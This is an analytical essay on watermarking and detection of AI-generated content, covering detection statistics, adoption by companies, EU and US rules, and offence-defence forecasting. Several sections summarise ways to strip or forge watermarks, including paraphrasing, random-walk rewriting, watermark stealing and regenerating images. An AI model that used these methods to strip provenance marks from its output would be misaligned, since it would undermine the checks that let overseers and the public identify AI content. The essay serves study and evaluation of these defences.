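In Aaronson's method, the key settles every choice, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer each time. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026), textGrain avoids this by combining the two older methods. It sorts the vocabulary into groups, as a green list does, and gives the groups keyed random numbers, as Aaronson's method does for single tokens. It then favours the groups with high numbers, but only up to a set share of the entropy (the uncertainty about which token comes next). The rest of the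 choice stays random. Averaged over keys, each token keeps its original probability.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out what this costs. They consider a text of n tokens in which two things shrink as n grows: the share of positions that still carry the mark after editing, at the rate n^(−p), and the freedom of choice, at the rate n^(−q). Freedom here means one minus the probability of the likeliest token. Detection becomes reliable in long texts under these conditions:

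| Method | Detection is possible if | Largest p when q = 0 | Largest p when q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's | 2p + q < 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| textGrain, with a fixed design | p + q < 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A larger p means heavier editing. Both methods tolerate the same p where the model has plenty of choice, but textGrain tolerates a smaller p in predictable text. The result concerns growth rates in very long texts, so it doesn't give the detection rate for an essay. It does fit the weak performance in mathematics.

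Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that varied answers don't have to cause this loss. They construct a scheme that uses the same amount of entropy as textGrain and stays detectable where textGrain does not. They also prove that OpenAI's detector, which adds up the scores, is less efficient than the best possible test, and they propose a better one. With a better detector and the same watermark, OpenAI might therefore find some of the passages it now misses.

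Other comparisons support OpenAI's statement that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tried. *TextSeal2* (2026), by the makers of a rival watermark, reports that textGrain detects the most marked text at a given level of answer variety, though it slows generation. Uneven performance is common across the field. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues tested eight methods on seven tasks at three levels of freedom and found that the methods performed inconsistently.

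### What the sceptics predicted about removal

Sceptics argued from the start that people could remove text watermarks. Kirchenbauer and colleagues partly answered this by calculating that an opponent who knows the lists and chooses every change for maximum damage can alter 200 tokens out of 1,000 and still leave a z-score of about 6.3. Removing the mark from a long text would require changing roughly a quarter of the tokens. The calculation assumes an extreme version of the method, in which the model never uses a red token, so the mark starts out much stronger than a practical one.

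In OpenAI's editing test of a deployed watermark, detection fell from 92% to 66% with 10% of the words changed and to 17% with 25% changed. On the same assumption as before, these rates correspond to average scores of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4. Changing a tenth of the words removed more than a quarter of the signal's strength, as one would expect if each token's signal also depends on its neighbours. Changing a quarter of the words did turn out to be roughly enough to remove the watermark, even without knowledge of the key.

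Google acknowledges that translation can also greatly reduce confidence in a SynthID-Text match, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). The article cites a 2024 study of three other methods in which translation sometimes reduced detection to close to chance. Anthropic says Claude's watermark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. It has not published detection rates, so people outside the company can't tell how much editing counts as light.

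These results raise doubts about whether marks can survive paraphrasing, as the European Commission's Code calls for. The Code's lower limit is 200 tokens, a length at which textGrain misses a fifth of psychology passages even when they are unedited.

*Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?*, a blog post, estimates the shortest text that can hold a watermark. It predicted that making a watermark robust would significantly reduce its efficiency, so a robust watermark would need a longer text.

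### The impossibility argument of Zhang and colleagues

The most general prediction came in November 2023 from Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They define a strong watermark as one that an opponent with limited computing power cannot erase without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. They prove that no such watermark can exist if the opponent can judge whether an altered version of the content is still good, and can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving its quality.

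In the proof, the opponent makes a long series of such changes and discards any that lower the quality. If the changes can eventually lead from any good version to any other, the result is close to a random choice among all good versions, whatever the starting point. Most good versions cannot carry the mark, since a checker would otherwise flag a great deal of text that was never watermarked. The final version is therefore very unlikely to carry it. The argument does not depend on how the watermark works or on whether the opponent knows the method. Ponde and colleagues later used a similar random walk to argue that rewriting could defeat detectors.

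Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already objected on practical grounds that an opponent who paraphrases with a weaker model would get worse text, and that one with an equally strong model would not need the watermarked model. Zhang and colleagues answered that a weaker model may be enough, because judging and adjusting a text is easier than writing it. In tests, they removed several published text and image watermarks with little loss of quality. They also predicted that their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as AI improves.

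Whether the assumptions hold depends on the content. A fixed legal formula or a short proof may have only a few good versions that can't be reached from one another by small changes, but such texts barely carry a watermark anyway. For ordinary prose, Anthropic and OpenAI have in effect conceded that the assumptions hold, since neither claims that its watermark survives a full rewrite.

The theorem does not cover people who make no effort to evade detection. In a 2025 Axios interview, *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism*, Aaronson accepted that every detection method has workarounds but said that most academic cheats are "pretty low effort". Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* similarly forecast that watermarks would mainly help to manage content from popular models and be "of limited use in high-stakes settings", and the results so far fit that forecast.

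### Forgery

A forger instead wants a person's text to carry an AI company's mark. This risk follows from the trade-off in the green-list method, because anyone who learns which words the key favours can use them. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) tested the published schemes of the time. For under $50 in fees, they could both imitate and remove the marks, with an average success rate of over 80%.

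That result shows that the warning was right for research schemes, but there is no comparable outside test of forgery for the watermarks now in use. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its text detector, citing the risk of missed marks and false positives. Restricting access also stops forgers from checking whether their forgeries pass, but it prevents outsiders from confirming the published error rates. Leibowicz and colleagues described the same dilemma for deepfake detectors.

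### Image watermarks

A picture can carry a much stronger signal than a paragraph because a program can slightly alter many pixels without any visible change. But in 2022 Aaronson thought that a pixel-level watermark was "too easy to remove" and hoped to put one into the model's internal representation of the picture instead.

In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 2026), OpenAI announced that it was adding Google's SynthID, a pixel-level watermark, to its images alongside C2PA metadata. It extended the watermark to audio in July. According to the announcement, a watermark "can be more durable through transformations like screenshots", which strip the metadata. OpenAI's help page, *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*, lists compression, cropping, noise and format conversion among the changes that can degrade a watermark. The two statements are compatible, but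 neither can be tested without a detection rate for each kind of change. OpenAI's public checker treats a missing signal as inconclusive, which is the right policy because the watermark can be lost.

Outside researchers have found that image watermarks survive ordinary processing much better than deliberate removal. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the published watermark RivaGAN. Conventional distortions removed at most 3% of the marks, while redrawing the picture with a generative model removed 93% to 99%. In a public contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, the winning team removed about 96% of the marks with little effect on the pictures' quality. These tests used research watermarks, so they do not give a removal rate for the current version of SynthID.

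### Grading the watermark claims

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson (2022): a few hundred tokens give a reasonable signal | Held under stated conditions | Right for unedited prose; much weaker in mathematics |
| Aaronson (2022): paraphrase by another AI will defeat the mark | Held | Companies do not claim to survive a full rewrite |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023): detection from 25 tokens | Held under stated conditions | Needs a strong mark and plenty of choice |
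| Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023): removal takes changes to about a quarter of the tokens | Held under stated conditions | Calculated for long texts with no red tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023): no watermark withstands every capable opponent | Held under stated conditions | Depends on the two assumptions |
| OpenAI's internal documents (2024): 99.9% effective | Cannot be scored | No length or false positive rate |
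| Anthropic (2026): Claude's mark survives light editing | Cannot be scored | No published rates |
| OpenAI (2026): SynthID can outlast metadata in images | Cannot be scored | No rates for each kind of change |

OpenAI never released the tool behind the 99.9% figure, so textGrain's results cannot refute it. They do show that the watermark that eventually appeared misses more than 1 in 1,000 ChatGPT texts, at least for passages of up to 400 tokens, so a reader who expected 99.9% detection from OpenAI in 2024 would have been wrong about it.

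## Predictions about whether companies would mark their output

In 2024 OpenAI had a text watermark that was 99.9% effective according to its own documents, but did not release it. In October 2026 it released one that it says misses a good deal of text. A watermark's effectiveness therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a company will use it. Customers, rivals and the law also affect the decision, so a forecast about adoption needs separate evidence, namely a count of which companies marked what, and by when.

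### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The fifth, on marking AI output, covers "audio or visual content" but not text, according to the official document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each company could use provenance metadata, a watermark or both, and also had to develop a tool for checking whether a picture or recording came from its own system.

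The commitment also covered only models more powerful than any on the market at the time, and only systems that a company introduced after developing its marking method. It set no deadline for developing that method. It excluded the standard voices of AI assistants and content that people can readily tell from reality. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

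A White House official stressed to reporters that the commitment "applies to audio and visual content", SecurityWeek reported. Some of the press missed this, including Silicon UK, whose article *AI Firms Agree Safeguards, Including Watermarks For AI Content* listed text first among the content the companies would watermark. Anyone who relied on that article would have counted ChatGPT's unmarked essays as a broken promise, although OpenAI had not promised to mark them.

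Eight more companies signed in September 2023. The text for that round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same "audio or visual" wording in its marking clause. Apple joined in July 2024.

### What the signatories had done by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, four of them about marking, and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, then worked with the rest of the team to settle any differences between their scores.

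| Signatory | Marking in use by the end of 2024 | Marking score |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | C2PA metadata on Firefly images | 100% |
| Amazon | Watermark on Titan images | 100% |
| Google | SynthID watermark on images and audio | 100% |
| Meta | Watermark on Meta AI images | 100% |
| Microsoft | C2PA metadata on Bing's AI images | 100% |
| OpenAI | C2PA metadata on DALL-E 3 images | 100% |
| Stability AI | Metadata on images from its online service | 75% |
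| Apple | No published evidence found | 0% |
| Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI | None, because their main models made no pictures or sound | 100% |

The average score for marking was 92.2%, the highest for any of the eight commitments, but half the companies passed only because they had nothing to mark. Among the other eight the average was 83.9%, which was still higher than for any other commitment. (Stability AI's 75% follows from the overall average, since 14 companies scored 100% and Apple scored zero.)

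A full score was also fairly easy to get. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any published step that met a minimum standard, and did not test whether a mark was "robust", which the commitment requires. Google got its point for a checking tool because a scientific paper described one, whether or not the public could use it. The method can also score a company too low. Apple got a zero because the search found no document five months after Apple had signed, but a company may mark its images without publishing anything about it.

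James Steyer, head of the children's media group Common Sense Media, warned in 2023 that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. The average score over all 30 questions was 53%, which partly supports him, but he would have been mostly wrong about marking. Pictures were probably easier to mark than other content, because the C2PA format already existed, attaching a record does not change the picture, and few customers had a reason to object.

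### The sceptics' case about text

Text was different because many users did not want anyone to be able to recognise it as AI-generated. OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story in August 2024, reported that the question also specified that a rival did not have watermarks. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every company marked its text.

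The programmer and blogger Simon Willison argued in August 2024 that a company that watermarked its text would lose customers without stopping students from cheating. A watermark might make sense if ChatGPT were the only capable chatbot, he wrote, but several companies now sold good models, and a student determined to cheat could use one without a watermark.

The argument is stronger than the survey used to support it. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, and those who use a product less may still keep using it. More than 70% of respondents did not say they would cut back. Still, a company has little reason to accept even a small loss when the benefit goes mostly to teachers and editors.

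OpenAI did hold the tool back, although it had been ready for nearly a year. The word "scraps" in the headline goes further than OpenAI did, since the company said it was still considering the method while it studied alternatives. It also gave other reasons, including how easily people could get around the watermark and the risk of stigma for people who use AI to write in a second language, so the survey may not have decided the matter. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had been more eager in June 2023. In a video with the EU commissioner Thierry Breton, he said he "would love to show" OpenAI's work on watermarks "very soon", according to Dawn's *Tech titans promise watermarks to identify AI creations* (2023). OpenAI added metadata to its images within a year, but its text watermark took more than three years.

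Willison's argument implies that companies will not watermark their text without a common rule, but will if a rule binds all the main rivals, because most of the disadvantage would then disappear.

Google began to watermark Gemini's text in 2024, when no law required it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral waited for the law. There is no published sign that Google lost users. But this is a weak test of the argument that watermarking would drive users away, because at first almost nobody outside Google could check a text for the mark. Students, for example, had little reason to avoid Gemini if their teachers could not detect the watermark.

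### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. Unlike the White House commitments, the duty includes text. According to the European Commission's summary, the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A text watermark can therefore be much weaker than an image watermark and still be lawful. The article exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially change the user's input.

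A machine-readable mark is different from a label that readers see. Other parts of Article 50 require anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose it. They also require disclosure of AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A company that violates Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

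The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, and nobody has to mark content generated before August, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. California's AI Transparency Act also came into force on 2 August. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, calls it very similar, but it covers images, video and audio, not text.

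The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies have a practical reason to sign. For signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). A company that chooses another method has to show that the method is adequate, and authorities in different countries will assess it case by case.

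About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, and 266 by 18 November, but more than 60% of the 266 made no commitment to mark AI content. The marking commitments are in the section for companies that provide AI systems, which has 103 signatories by the European Commission's count. The other section, for organisations that publish AI content, has 219, including 56 that signed both. Some of the 103 may not mark any output of their own, because the first section is also open to firms that only sell marking tools.

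Only six of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments have signed the section for providers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and the image company Black Forest Labs have also signed it. Amazon, Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were not on the November list, but the law still applies to them in Europe.

OpenAI announced its support for the final Code in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) on 11 June 2026, a day after the Commission published it. Two years earlier, OpenAI had held back its own watermark. Its position changed as one would expect from Willison's argument once the same rule applies to every rival, but this does not prove that competition was the reason.

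### How four companies introduced text watermarks

| Company | Start | Where the mark is on | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | Gemini | Testers whom Google admits, from May 2025 |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | All supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and some business customers |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; elsewhere only if a developer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
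| Mistral | 2 December 2026 | Its Vibe assistant; for developers only if they turn it on | Anyone |

Google was furthest ahead. According to Information Age, it was already watermarking most of its AI text, images, audio and video when the duty to mark AI output began.

Anthropic went furthest beyond what the law requires. It marks text from supported models wherever it offers Claude, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has added the watermark to many models released before August. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings. Claude also attaches C2PA metadata to the image files it creates. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* objects that the press covered this as a broad milestone, when it involves only text and a few file types. That is true, but Claude had no other output to mark,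 since it does not generate audio or video.

OpenAI has kept close to the legal minimum for text. It said in its announcement that it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", and that starting regionally would let it learn from real use. Developers who build on its models can turn the watermark on for one project or a whole organisation, according to OpenAI's *EU AI Act*. If they leave it off and sell a product in Europe, they have to meet the marking duty another way.

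Mistral, a French company, announced its marking system on the day the grace period ended. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains that the mark is always on in Vibe, even for other companies' models that run there. The mark is off by default for developers because some may want to use their own marking system.

The legal duty brought text watermarks to the main consumer chatbots, but the sceptics' reasoning still fits how OpenAI and Mistral introduced them, because each company leaves the mark off for some customers who could switch to a competitor. Anthropic's decision is harder to explain that way, since it marks text in countries where ChatGPT does not.

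That difference has created a natural test of OpenAI's survey. If many people avoid a marked chatbot when an unmarked one is available, Claude should have done worse against ChatGPT outside the EU than inside it since August. None of the companies has published figures that would show this. Prices and new models also move users between chatbots, so only a large effect would be visible.

The result also depends on who can use the detectors. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations includes regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations, so a university could in principle check an essay. OpenAI decides case by case who can check text, although anyone can use its checker for images and audio. Neither company's text watermark identifies the user. Mistral's public page is the most open, but Mistral warns that it may flag a whole document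 when only part of it carries the mark. A teacher could easily think such a result applies to every paragraph.

### How far the marks reach readers

By August 2026 the large AI providers had settled on the C2PA metadata standard for images, audio and video, according to InfoQ. The metadata helps people only if it is still attached when the file reaches them and their software displays it. OpenAI warns that uploading or sharing a file can remove it.

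Meta said in February 2024 that it would use such signals to label AI images from other companies' generators on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its "Made with AI" label then appeared on real photographs that people had retouched with ordinary editing software, because the software recorded the use of an AI tool in the metadata. The metadata was accurate, but the label misled people, so Meta changed it to "AI info" in July 2024.

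In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA metadata attached, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The test used only one video and took place more than a year ago, so the platforms may do better now. But it shows that in 2025 a generator could mark its output properly and most viewers would still learn nothing from the mark.

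Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave a larger gap in marking. The program that picks each word adds the text watermark, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Under Mistral's instructions, customers who host its models themselves have to set up the secret values, sign files with their own certificate and keep the keys. A business that needs to comply will do this, but someone who wants unmarked text can skip it. The AI Act does not exempt open-source systems from Article 50, but a marking rule is hard to enforce against someone running a model at home.

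Soon after Anthropic announced its watermark, a developer released a program that he says removes it, CREATe reports. No one has published an independent test of the program, but his claim is plausible because Claude's watermark does not survive a full rewrite.

### Whether partial marking makes fakes more believable

Some critics argue that these gaps could make marking harmful. People used to seeing labels on AI pictures may assume that an unlabeled picture is real, which would make a forger's unlabeled picture more convincing.

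Experimental evidence from a related field supports this. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), showed more than 5,000 people a mix of true and false news headlines and put warnings on some of the false ones. Readers believed the headlines with warnings slightly less, but they believed the false headlines without warnings more than a comparison group that saw no warnings did.

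An example with invented numbers illustrates when such trust is a mistake. Suppose 1,000 pictures circulate, half of them AI-made, and 50 of the AI pictures are deliberate fakes. The companies mark 400 of the 450 harmless AI pictures.

| | No marking | Forgers avoid all marks | Marks remain on 30 of 50 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked pictures | 1,000 | 600 | 570 |
| AI-made, among the unmarked | 50% | 17% | 12% |
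| Deliberate fakes, among the unmarked | 5% | 8.3% | 3.5% |

In the middle column, an unmarked picture is now less likely to come from an AI but more likely to be a deliberate fake, because marking has removed harmless AI pictures from the unmarked group and left the fakes. In the last column, an unmarked picture is less likely to be a fake than before. Marking reduces the share of fakes among unmarked pictures only if fakes are marked more often than pictures as a whole.

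The accuracy of each column depends on who is doing the forging. If Aaronson is right that most people who cheat make little effort, the last column is closer to reality, at least for students and casual hoaxers. The middle column is more realistic for a state propaganda agency or a professional fraudster.

The best reply to the critics is that the harm comes from people assuming that unmarked content is genuine, a mistake companies and platforms can correct. Anthropic and OpenAI already warn against this assumption, but people who don't read help pages won't see the warning. A stronger remedy is to mark genuine content as well. In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues also put "verified" tags on some true headlines, and the extra belief in untagged false ones disappeared. Signed records from cameras could do the same for photographs, if enough cameras produced them and platforms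 displayed them. Until then, the critics' warning applies to any platform that labels only some of its AI pictures.

### Grading the adoption forecasts

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven companies (July 2023): they will mark AI images and audio | Held under stated conditions | The five that made such content had a method by the end of 2024; whether it was robust is untested |
| Apple (July 2024): the same promise | Cannot be scored | No deadline and no published evidence |
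| Altman (June 2023): OpenAI would love to show its watermarks "very soon" | Cannot be scored | A wish, with no product or date |
| Sceptics: without a legal duty, companies will not watermark text | Held under stated conditions | Right for OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral; wrong for Google |
| Sceptics: a company that marks alone will lose users | Cannot be scored | No published figures on users |
| Sceptics' argument: with a duty on all rivals, companies will watermark text | Held under stated conditions | Right for the main consumer chatbots in Europe; often off by default for developers |
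| EU: providers will mark their output by the legal dates | Held under stated conditions | Right for four large providers' main products; nobody has counted the rest |
| White House (2023): people will easily be able to tell AI images and audio | Failed | Seven of eight platforms gave viewers no notice in the 2025 test |

The EU's grade is provisional because the last deadline passed only on 2 December 2026 and regulators have not yet reported on compliance. The White House's grade applies to the first two years because the White House set no date for its goal. That grade is based on a single video, but meeting a goal of making AI content easy to recognise should not depend on which platform a viewer uses.

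## How to forecast a contest between detection and evasion

A detector can catch nearly every essay that students paste from a chatbot and still miss many careful imitations of a particular writer. A forecaster who wants to apply a past result to a new case should therefore first check that the conditions match. Five questions, in this order, bring out the conditions that have mattered most:

1. Does the forecast concern ordinary use or a determined opponent?
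2. Who moves last, and how fast can each side retrain?
3. Who has access to the other side's tool?
4. Which error is costly, and to whom?
5. Does anyone have a reason or a duty to deploy the defence?

Much of the relevant theory comes from research on the offence-defence balance in military studies and computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. Other writers use the term for relative spending, the extent of the damage or the difficulty of an attack, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours. A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by naming one measure, such as the share of AI passages that a detector misses at a false positive rate of 1%.

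### Ordinary users and determined opponents

Leibowicz and colleagues sort people who want to avoid detection by skill. Some can only use ready-made tools, others can probe a detector and combine published methods, and a few can invent new ones. Expert methods spread when researchers publish them and hobbyists build them into free software that anyone can use. A forecast for several years ahead should assume that some of today's expert methods will become consumer products, as rewriting tools already have. Jabarian and Imas tested one such tool, which badly weakened GPTZero but hardly affected Pangram.

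The best starting point for a forecast about ordinary use is a test on content that people left unedited or edited for reasons other than evading detection. For a forecast about a determined opponent, it is a test in which someone tried to evade a detector using a method its maker had not prepared for.

### Who moves last as both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more into a contest. In one of their models, a computer system has N flaws, and the two sides search for them separately and at random. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it. If each side finds x flaws, the expected number that the attacker can use is

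x × (N − x) / N

| Flaws found by each side (of 10) | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

As both sides increase their effort, the attacker gains at first by finding gaps, and the defender gains later by closing the remaining ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this pattern occurs when four conditions hold: fully defending a weak point stops attacks there, the defender can eventually cover every weak point, the attacker can find a gap until then, and success at one weak point is enough for the attack to achieve something.

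In text detection, a weak point is a way of producing AI text that a detector misses. Detectors now work well on text from ordinary prompts to the leading chatbots but are still weak on style imitation, so on this model further investment by both sides should favour the detectors. The comparison with software fails in two respects. First, the number of weak points isn't fixed, because each new generator, language or rewriting tool can add some. Second, a software fix closes a flaw completely, whereas a detector can catch an imitation only if it differs from real writing. Where imitations and real writing overlap, a detector that catches more imitations will also wrongly flag more human writers.

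Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile defence to be an exception. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship probably can't surround itself with a wall of them, so if both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. A platform that scans uploads is in a similar position. A detector that misses 10% of fakes lets through 100 out of 1,000 and 100,000 out of a million. So a forecast that the detector will keep its accuracy could come true while the number of undetected fakes grows a thousandfold.

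The model has only one round, but makers of detectors and generators respond to each other repeatedly, so speed matters too. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) calculates the chance of at least one breach when many attackers face several layers of computer defences. That chance depends heavily on how quickly defenders detect an attack compared with how quickly attackers get past each layer. Defenders can also slow an attack down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions. A bank can likewise delay a payment that a caller has requested.

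The record of detection fits this emphasis on speed. GPTZero improved greatly over three years of updates, while the image detector RINE, which Chrysidis and colleagues left unchanged, caught far fewer of the newer AI images. Defenders also have an advantage when content is stored. A university that keeps its students' essays can run next year's detector on them, when the students can no longer change them. By contrast, someone who answers a phone call has to judge the voice at once.

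*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a mathematical model of AI in cybersecurity in which a defender's early advantage can erode as the defender invests more, because that investment also raises the return on the attacker's investment. A detector could lose its advantage in a similar way, since a tool that evades it becomes more valuable as more schools use the detector.

Generator quality sets another limit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that whether a technology favours offence or defence matters most near a performance ceiling, when defenders can no longer rely on having a better model. Generated video is probably closer to that ceiling than generated text, since viewers already find the best short clips as realistic as genuine footage.

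### Access to the other side's tool

An opponent who can run a detector can revise a text until it passes. In experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues, paraphrasing reduced detection more when the paraphraser could consult the detector.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) discuss the same problem while considering whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Their example is the news generator Grover. When its developers used their detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available.

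They also argue that publication makes the most difference to people of middling skill, who can apply a method but couldn't have discovered it. Experts may discover it anyway, and beginners can't use it until someone turns it into a tool. A forecaster who sees a newly published evasion method should therefore expect its effect to depend on whether an easy-to-use tool follows.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing a significant share of AI research will harm security more than it helps. They contrast AI with computer security, where a company can often fix a published flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user. Their pessimism applies less well to commercial text detectors, which are closer to the software case. Companies run these detectors on their own servers, so an update reaches every customer at once, and they can use a published test such as Epoch AI's to see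 where to improve. The pessimism applies better to phone calls and family photographs, where no single company can update the defence.

### Costly errors and the decision to deploy

A forecaster should set the acceptable false positive rate before estimating how many fakes a detector will miss. A newspaper that uses a detector's flags only as a reason to investigate can accept more false alarms than a university that uses them in disciplinary hearings, so the same detector may be good enough for the newspaper but not for the university.

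People trying to evade detection also face consequences when they fail, but the severity varies. A spammer loses almost nothing when a filter blocks a message. The political consultant behind a January 2024 robocall in New Hampshire that faked Joe Biden's voice faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, according to PolitiFact.

Even an accurate detector helps only if people use it. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that growing investment eventually favours defence, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that this holds only if defenders do invest, and that many organisations, unlike large technology companies, cannot be relied on to do so. Price therefore matters as well as accuracy. Jabarian and Imas calculated that each correct flag from Pangram cost half as much as one from Originality.ai and a little over a third as much as one from GPTZero. Some defences also have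 drawbacks for everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that detecting cloned voices on phone calls might require surveillance of the calls and a great deal of computing, and might raise false alarms about ordinary conversations. A legal duty can overcome reluctance to adopt a defence, as it did for text watermarks in Europe.

### Bill Gates's forecast about spam

Spam is the best-known earlier contest between a filter and people trying to evade it. In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told the World Economic Forum, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CBS News' *Gates*, he described puzzles that only a person could solve and calculations that would take too much computing power for anyone sending millions of messages. He was most hopeful about a payment that the sender would lose if the recipient did not want the message. A Microsoft spokesman told Datamation,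 more cautiously, that spam would fall to "a very manageable level".

Gates's forecast failed, and the payment scheme never caught on. Spam made up about 60% of email when he spoke, and a later Microsoft report, cited in Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*, put it at 97%. Two years after the forecast, Scott Chasin, an executive at an email security firm, told CRN in *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* that anyone could see it had failed by looking in their inbox. By then, spammers had begun to send from networks of hijacked computers and to vary their wording to confuse filters.

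Filters nevertheless made spam a smaller nuisance for many users, and Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* observed that whether spam had been solved depended on what "solving" meant. Spam was still 45% of email traffic in 2025, according to Kaspersky (2026). But Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, though Google gives no false positive rate. On those figures, about 450 of every 1,000 incoming messages are spam, and fewer than one of them reaches the inbox. The volume of attacks is therefore a poor measure of whether a defence works.

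Text detectors have less evidence to use than spam filters, so the filters' success doesn't show that detectors will do as well. Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists the evidence the filters use, including the sender's internet address and domain, whether bulk senders have proved their identity, and users' reports, while a text detector has only the text. Spammers also send so many copies that the first few reports can help block the rest, but a student hands in an essay once, so there are no earlier reports to use.

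The incentives and the consequences of errors differ too. Google runs both the mail service and its spam filter, so it has a strong incentive to keep improving the filter. One new AI model blocked 20% more spam and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports a day, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*. When Gmail misfiles a genuine message, the recipient can still find it in the spam folder, but a student can't undo a wrong accusation so easily. Spam filtering is a better guide to what social media platforms could achieve, because they can also see who posts, how often and from where.

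### Warnings about deepfakes in elections

Forecasts of the harm that fakes would do need the same scrutiny as claims about detectors. At a congressional hearing in June 2019, the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, urged social media companies to act before "viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". Danielle Citron, a law professor, said deepfakes could tip an election.

Deepfakes played almost no part in the 2020 US campaign. Giorgio Patrini, whose company Sensity tracked them, said afterwards that they had not contributed to the upsets. Most of the misleading videos that circulated were real footage with a false description or a conventional edit. One edit made Biden appear to greet a crowd in Florida as Minnesotans. Two groups made prominent political deepfakes to influence voters, but both did so openly, to warn about the technology.

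Paul Barrett of New York University, who had put deepfakes first in a list of disinformation predictions for 2020, replied that the warnings may have worked by convincing would-be deepfake makers that others would quickly expose them. This is possible and hard to refute, because nobody can observe how the election would have gone without the warnings. But the people who spread crudely edited videos also risked exposure, and that risk did not stop them. A simpler explanation is that ordinary editing was easier and worked well enough. Facebook and Twitter had introduced rules against deepfakes early in 2020, but neither appears to have used them in the campaign, so the rules could only have worked as a deterrent.

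Warnings about AI disinformation were stronger before 2024. In a review of that year's elections, the Munich Security Conference recalled that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, had compared it to an "atomic bomb". The conference found that up to September 2024, AI had been less common and less effective in disinformation campaigns than widely expected. Its most worrying example was a fake recording from late 2023 in which the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party unexpectedly lost a few days later, but the timing alone does not show that the recording changed the result.

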